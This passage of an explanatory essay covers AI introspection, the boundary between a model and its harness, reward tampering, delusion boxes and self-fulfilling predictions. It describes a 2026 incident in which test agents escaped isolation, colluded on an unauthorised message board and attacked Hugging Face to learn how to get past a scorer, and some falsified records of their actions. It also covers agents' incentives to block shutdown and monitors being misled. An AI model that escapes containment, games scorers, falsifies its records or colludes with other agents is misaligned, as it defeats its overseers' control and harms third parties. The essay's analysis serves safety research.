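The replacement worked even after the answer was finished, so the model seems to make the comparison only when asked. G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activity as the model's intention, but it also represents the question. If that activity represents a question about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the model could detect that something is wrong without any record of what it had intended to write.

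*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment on planted thoughts to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anyone had planted a concept and detected only 0.3% of planted concepts. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied that a concept had been planted, there were signs of detection inside the network, which faded in the last few layers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has registered nothing.

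### Recognising one's own writing

A model can also be given its own writing in a new conversation, without the text that came before it. It then has to recognise the writing from its style or content, much as a person might recognise an old essay without remembering writing it.

Research from 2024 gave mixed results on whether language models can recognize text they wrote. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own text from other writers' to some extent and tended to prefer it. Davidson and colleagues found that models did not consistently recognize their own text, because they picked the answer they judged best.

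*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found little sign that they could recognize their own text. With ten possible authors, a model can score 90% by always answering no when asked if it wrote a text, and most of the models scored lower. They rarely identified any text as their own, and when asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

G. and Lindsey found clearer evidence by measuring how models responded to their own text instead of asking them about it. They used entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Five models from different developers each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 questions. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.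 A difference of 0.1 to 0.4 nats is equivalent to having about 10% to 50% more equally likely tokens to choose from when reading another model's text.

The effect was almost absent before developers trained the models as assistants. In OLMo 3, which has public versions from each stage of training, it first appeared after the model had learned to imitate example replies, and only for text marked as the assistant's. Later stages extended it to text without that marker. G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may arise partly because developers train the model only on the assistant's words. If so, masking out everyone else's words during training may also lead the model to treat them differently from its own afterwards. The model wouldn't need to learn this distinction from the consequences of its own actions, since the first stages used text it hadn't generated.

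This effect is not the same as knowing who wrote a text. It comes partly from the model's response to how surprising each token is. When G. and Lindsey altered the model's internal measure of surprise, the model's uncertainty changed. But its explicit reports about prefills did not depend on this measure and relied on other activity. The low scores in *Know Thyself?* are therefore compatible with some implicit recognition.

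G. and Lindsey used simple prompts, so they don't know what happens when a model's own writing alternates with long search results and files, as it does when a model works as an agent.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers build language-model agents. A trained model, which the paper calls the learned core, writes plans and requests. Ordinary software, the runtime, reads those requests, carries them out and returns the results as text. The paper calls the boundary between the core and the runtime the Cartesian cut. This cut lies inside the agent, whereas the Cartesian line in AIXI separates the agent from the world.

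Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train ticket. The model writes a request to search the timetable. The runtime checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the results to the model's text. The runtime may also control whether a failed search is retried and when the agent has to stop. The model has information about these rules only if the runtime adds it to the text.

Separating the model from the tools that carry out its requests has several advantages. Developers can start with a model that has already learned from human writing how people plan journeys and write code, instead of having an agent discover everything by trial and error. They can replace a tool without retraining the model. People can also record requests as they pass between the model and its tools, block some of them and limit how often the agent acts.

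It also has costs:

- Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of a tool's output can change what the agent does, even when the task is the same. A model may therefore seem less capable than it is until someone improves the software around it.
- Anything the model needs to convey to the runtime, such as how uncertain it is, has to fit into words or the fields of a request.
- A model trained mostly on other people's records may write fluently about a plan without knowing how likely it is to succeed with its own tools.
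- People may trust the model's written reasoning because they can read it, but it need not reflect what actually led to the request.

The paper contrasts this design with the brain, where the systems that predict are closely connected to those that control movement. It argues that all of a Cartesian agent's internal states must pass through the text. That claim is too strong within a single conversation, since the concepts Lindsey planted affected later replies without ever appearing in the text. The claim is more accurate for anything that has to last beyond the conversation.

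Developers can move the agent–environment boundary by keeping more control outside the model, using it only to advise people who then act, or by training the model to handle more of the control itself. The paper predicts that the second approach will become more common, because reinforcement learning on long tasks can teach a model when to retry, what to remember and when to stop. Agents may then cope better with small changes in the software, but people will have fewer places to inspect or block what the agents do. The paper includes no experiment that measures this trade-off.

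### Where a language-model agent ends

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a loop that combines a language model with the surrounding software, called a harness, so the model alone is not an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a reason for including the harness: a request is not yet an action. If a model writes a command to delete a file and the harness refuses to run it, the file is still there. In training, however, every token of that command counts as the model's action.

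Where to draw the line depends on what someone wants to know.

| What the line encloses | What it helps to explain | Something left outside |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | What training changed | What the user asked today |
| One conversation | Whether the model treats a word as its own | Notes from last week |
| The model, its software and its memory files | How the agent behaves over months | The websites it visits |
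| All the copies working on a task | Who completed the task | The person who assigned it |

A model's weights stay the same while people use it, and they can serve thousands of conversations at once. They also don't fully determine what the model treats as its own writing. G. and Lindsey had one model write as eight characters, such as a pirate, and then read the text as the same character or another. The model was less uncertain when it read as the character that had written the text, and least uncertain when that character was the default assistant.

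Some software keeps an agent's notes for long periods and loads them into later conversations. These memory files raise the problem of Otto's notebook again. Treating the files as part of the agent helps to predict what it will do, since it may follow a plan that it wrote a month ago. But a note usually leaves out the conversation that led to it. When the model reads the note, it has no earlier prediction to compare with the text, so it can't check whether it meant to write it. If someone has edited the file, the model can judge only by the style and content, whereas Otto might also recognise his own handwriting.

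Tools are harder to assign to either the agent or the environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as everything it can reach with its tools and permissions. An administrator who gives an agent access to a company's email therefore enlarges what it can do without changing the model. Under Sutton and Barto's rule about control, the email system is still part of the environment, because the agent can't guarantee that a message will arrive.

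The boundary is even harder to draw when an agent works with copies of itself. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes coding agents that start several sub-agents, run them at the same time and merge their results. Suppose an agent starts three copies of itself to look for a bug, each in a different file. The copies share weights and perhaps instructions, but none can access what the others are computing. When one finds the bug, its report reaches the original agent as text from a tool. If developers then train the model on everything the group did, the report counts as an action in the record of the copy that wrote it and as an observation in the record of the agent that read it.

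## What goes wrong when the assumed line is not the real one

A system can sometimes act across the agent–environment boundary its designers assumed. Engineers may assume that an agent can't alter its own reward, that a purely predictive program doesn't affect what it predicts, or that nothing gets out of a closed test. When one of these assumptions fails, the system may do well by its own measure while doing something nobody wanted.

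### A reward function within reach

Sutton and Barto assume that the agent can't change how its reward is calculated. In a real machine, a program on a nearby computer usually does the calculation, and a capable agent may find a way to change that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when an agent would have a reason to do so. It mentions a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre. The rats kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

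Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and special symbols for the agent's decisions and rewards. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from a decision, through that thing, to a reward. In the standard model, every path to a reward goes through the state of the world. An agent that can change its reward function has another path as well:

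- action → state → reward
- action → reward function → reward

An agent has no reason to tamper if the diagram contains no path that could create one. Finding such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, an agent that already receives the highest reward in every state gains nothing by changing its reward function.

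In their main example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds, so Θ_diamond should be 1 and Θ_rock should be −1, but the program starts by mistakenly rewarding rocks. A user on the agent's direct route corrects both values if the agent passes her. Two other squares each flip the sign of one value when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both values to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

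Everitt and colleagues can call this tampering only because they have said which squares in the grid represent the reward function and how the agent should behave around them.

### Planning with the current reward function

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function. At step k, the agent would maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so it would gain nothing by later switching to a function that gives higher rewards. Similarly, a mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her happy but indifferent to them.

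This removes one incentive but can create another. If the agent foresees that it will collect diamonds after meeting the user, it avoids her, because collecting diamonds is a loss under its current reward function. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that plans as if it will always use its current reward function, even though it may not.

| How the agent plans | What it does | What it collects |
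|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and allows for later changes | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Passes the user on its way | Diamonds |

The agent in the last row accepts correction because its model of itself is wrong. It assumes that nothing will change how it chooses, the same assumption that could lead AIXI to drop an anvil on its own processor. It therefore has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, or to seek out the user if she isn't in its way. The result also holds only if the reward function affects the world through the agent's actions and in no other way. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

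Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence of what she wants. This agent goes to her as soon as it can, but it might also interrogate her by force to learn more. If its assumptions about how people give corrections are wrong, it may ignore a genuine correction. Another design predicts what reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Manipulating her gains this agent nothing, but it may ignore a correction that she makes only because of something it has actually done.

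### The delusion box

An agent can also leave its reward function intact and use false inputs to get reward from it. A self-driving car might stop driving after discovering a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the extreme case, a "delusion box" that an AI builds around itself and its reward function so that the AI controls all of the function's inputs.

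Everitt and colleagues model this with a grid in which the agent sees four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area. Planning with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function scores fake diamonds the same as real ones.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard suggested calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has covered its own lens may still have an accurate belief about where the real diamonds are. But the reward function has to decode those beliefs correctly, and further training can change how the agent encodes them. For example, (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90% confidence in one state before an update and in the opposite state afterwards.

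If the agent finds its way around with the same camera that the reward function uses, faking the view also makes it harder for the agent to navigate. Giving the reward function its own camera, even as a safeguard, removes this drawback, because the agent could then cover that camera and keep its own clear.

### What a goal refers to

Whether a delusion box is useful to an agent depends on the agent's goal. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on AI safety, assumes a boundary between agent and environment and sorts goals into four categories by what they refer to. These categories can be applied to the diamonds.

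| The goal is about | Example | Would a delusion box achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Diamonds are in the goal area | No |
| Observations | The agent sees diamonds there | Yes |
| Internal states | The agent is certain that they are there | Yes, and so might altering its own memory |
| Actions | The agent makes a pushing movement | No, but it could push just as well without one |

Researchers often call it "wireheading" when an agent manipulates its senses or internal states to satisfy its goal. The essay describes this concept as confused. If a designer wants real diamonds but gives an agent the goal of seeing diamonds, the agent can achieve its goal by faking them, and the mistake is the designer's.

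Goals about actions seem safer because an agent that cares only about its present action has no need to rearrange the world. This no longer holds if the agent also cares about its later actions. For example, an agent that wants people to approve of as many of its actions as possible, now and later, has a reason to stop them from switching it off.

Behaviour seldom reveals whether an agent's goal is about the world or about its own experiences. A woman who refuses to enter a perfect virtual world may care about the real one, or she may care only about her experiences and hate the experience of entering. An agent that wants to see diamonds will collect real ones until it learns that it can fake them. Training can't easily select the right kind of goal either, since rewarding an agent for actions that people approve of also rewards it for creating situations in which they approve.

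### Predictions that change what they predict

Programs that only make predictions have no actions in the formal sense, but people act on their predictions. If a forecaster publicly predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and push the price up. A collision warning can have the opposite effect, because the driver may brake in time to avoid the predicted collision. One medical program predicted that pneumonia was less dangerous for patients with asthma. This matched the records, but those patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the program to treat them less, more of them might have died.

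More than one forecast can be accurate when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if a well-known forecaster says 20%, but a 95% chance if she says 95%, because customers rush to withdraw. Both forecasts are right about the probability, but the expected squared error, p(1 − p), is 0.16 for the lower one and about 0.05 for the higher one. A forecaster paid to minimize this error can therefore expect to earn more by saying 95%, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

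In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning programs exploit such opportunities. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve the program's score but the program learns as if it weren't there. In their simplest test, a program predicts two numbers, A and B, at every step. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict.

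Predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but if A normally has a variance of 1, making A predictable reduces that error by 1. An ordinary learning algorithm doesn't learn to do this, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict high values for B. A copy that happened to do so got an easier task, scored better and was copied more often. No copy had to represent the effect of its predictions for this to happen.

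In a second test, a program chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by 0.5 and raised the reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero, so that only the immediate reward counted and the program should never have cooperated. But with population-based training, the program again often followed the hidden incentive, in this case by cooperating.

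Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection among copies. It tended to repeat its last choice, so it mostly cooperated when it had just cooperated, which was when the reward was higher. It credited the current choice with a reward that came from the previous one. The imitator made a similar mistake when it treated its own pull of a slot machine's arm as evidence that the arm was good.

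Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose program predicted which articles users would click on. By design, showing an article increased interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among equally accurate programs, those trained this way caused more change only when they were right more than 60% of the time.

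As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the programs among copies of the environment, so that each program's influence benefited whichever program came next. This largely worked in the two simple tests, although the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened at every step. It didn't work well on the simulated news site.

### If a predictor knew that it was acting

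A predictor that learns its outputs are actions could exploit them deliberately. The bank forecaster could choose whichever of the two accurate forecasts scores better. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a similar risk, that a question-answering system might hide its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions.

But keeping a predictor from learning about its own influence doesn't make it safe, as Krueger and colleagues' programs show. Learning about that influence can also make the predictor more useful. It could report to the bank's regulator that either of two forecasts would be accurate if published, and that publishing the higher one would probably cause the failure. Whether it would do so depends on what its training rewards. If training rewards only accuracy, learning more about its influence may just make the predictor better at causing predictable events.

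Such knowledge could also make it easier to hold a system to account. When a person causes harm, people ask what she knew and what she was trying to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to ask similar questions about AI agents, establishing their "motives" and tracing how training produced them. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

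If a population of programs came to influence its data through selection, there is no motive to find, so engineers would have to examine the selection process instead. A system that plans its influence may leave a record of its reasoning, but it may also learn to conceal that reasoning. Accountability therefore requires both a system that can identify its own actions and a record that the system can't alter.

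### A test that was not closed

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

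Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An agent that aims to solve a task and one that aims to get a passing score behave alike as long as the task can be solved. When it can't be, the agent that aims to solve it has a reason to report failure, but the one that aims for a passing score has a reason to tamper with the scorer, as these agents did.

OpenAI first said that its models were looking for test solutions, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026) reported in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the scorer worked, rather than in stealing answers. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They broke into another company partly to learn how to get past this check, which, as far as Wijk and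 colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) also says that agents most often joined to learn about the scorer. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources, so OpenAI's first account was partly right.

The agents' plans correspond closely to Everitt and colleagues' two kinds of tampering. Some agents looked for ways to change the grading itself, while others tried to falsify the records they expected the scorer to read. The agents were trying to manipulate a measure of success, but the incident doesn't show that they were maximising reward in the theory's sense. A test score need not be a reward that the model is learning from, and the investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to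 fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period they studied ended.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Treating the group as one agent explains it better, although the agents also duplicated one another's work and came into conflict. OpenAI had drawn a line around each agent that didn't account for how the message board connected them.

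The agents also recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, yet over 90% of those already established on the board quickly joined. Investigators were able to reconstruct why from that written reasoning. The agents expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

That reconstruction has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them and could redact confidential information. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They hadn't noticed it lying but weren't confident that they would have.

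### Containment, approval and short horizons

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. The company at first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The company's plan therefore includes stronger isolation, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and changes to their training.

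Better isolation would make such an escape harder, but researchers doubt that security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Everitt and colleagues make the same objection to isolating or encrypting a reward function to protect it, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents that gain nothing by escaping. Their designs still depend on the designer specifying the right reward, and they left turning them into practical algorithms to later work.

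OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have identified the attack as unsafe. Monitoring written reasoning also works only if agents don't disguise it. These agents showed little interest in doing that, which helped the investigators afterwards. But they tried to falsify records of their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts examined contained false entries, although the ones the investigators noticed were small tests. Greenblatt found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. He said publicly that he had no strong reason to suspect that the AI assisting the investigation had sabotaged it, but he expects this to change with future models.

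*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests replacing an agent that picks whichever action will bring the most approval with one that follows whichever decision rule its overseer would rate most highly. The first agent might try to persuade its overseer that it is conscious and deserves a reward. The overseer would give a low rating to a rule that openly included such manipulation, but a rule might look safe without being safe.

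The essay concludes that such agents may also need to be myopic, meaning that they never give up reward now for reward later. Krueger and colleagues' results show that this is hard to guarantee. They set their programs to ignore future rewards, but an outer round of selection still favoured the ones that gave up immediate reward for later reward.

### The case for an artificial line

Some of these safeguards need a sharper boundary between agent and environment than the physical world provides. The essay says that Cartesian boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory", and asks what would happen if an agent discovered this. People kept acting after they learned that they are made of atoms, so the agent would probably remain capable, but it might not remain safe. If its goal concerned only its own decision rule and it came to regard itself as the whole universe, its goal would then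 concern the whole universe.

This gives designers a reason to keep a line they know is artificial. The Cartesian cut between a language model and its software gives people a place to record and block the model's requests. Everitt and colleagues' agent accepts correction because it plans as if nothing could change its choices. Both simplifications are physically false, but they make the systems easier to control.

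There are two objections to drawing an artificial line between an agent and its environment. An agent that doesn't represent its own vulnerability won't protect itself from accidents, and an agent that learns enough may stop believing in the line. The line is also useful only if engineers enforce it. OpenAI's line between its test and the outside world was reasonable, but the agents could cross it. Engineers therefore have to test repeatedly that the line holds and plan for its failure.

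### People who still feel in control

A system can also influence the people who are supposed to control it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object to defining safe AI as AI that does what people intend. They argue that this definition treats people's intentions as fixed, when an AI system can help form them. If a system is trained to satisfy people, the easiest way to do so may be to give them goals that are easy to satisfy.

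They argue that people could lose control over their lives while still feeling, falsely, that they cause what happens. The psychological experiments make this plausible, since volunteers felt partly responsible for stopping a cursor that someone else had stopped. The driver who doesn't notice her lane-keeping system correcting her steering is in the same position.

Mitelut and colleagues simulated simple interactions in which a truthful, non-coercive AI system recommends actions. They report that repeated interaction can amplify small random biases and narrow people's choices. When the system could affect people's values, it changed those values drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple, so these results don't show how much real recommendations change anyone's values.

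Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that a system could be said to pre-empt someone's agency if it predicted her choices accurately enough, for example more than 30% of the time. This is less convincing. A waiter may correctly predict what a regular customer will order, but she still controls what she eats if he would have brought her something else had she asked. The prediction reduces her control only if someone uses it to change what she wants or can get.

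They propose making the preservation of human agency a separate goal for AI systems, alongside doing what people ask, and they consider fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. They discuss the objections that nobody could compute the effects on everyone's agency and that such protection would slow progress. They also want AI systems to do more of the work of judging whether people are losing agency, which would mean using a system to help measure its own influence.

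Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. People sometimes change their minds because they have heard good evidence or a good argument, and a news program that lost points whenever a reader's interests changed would have a reason to keep such arguments from her.
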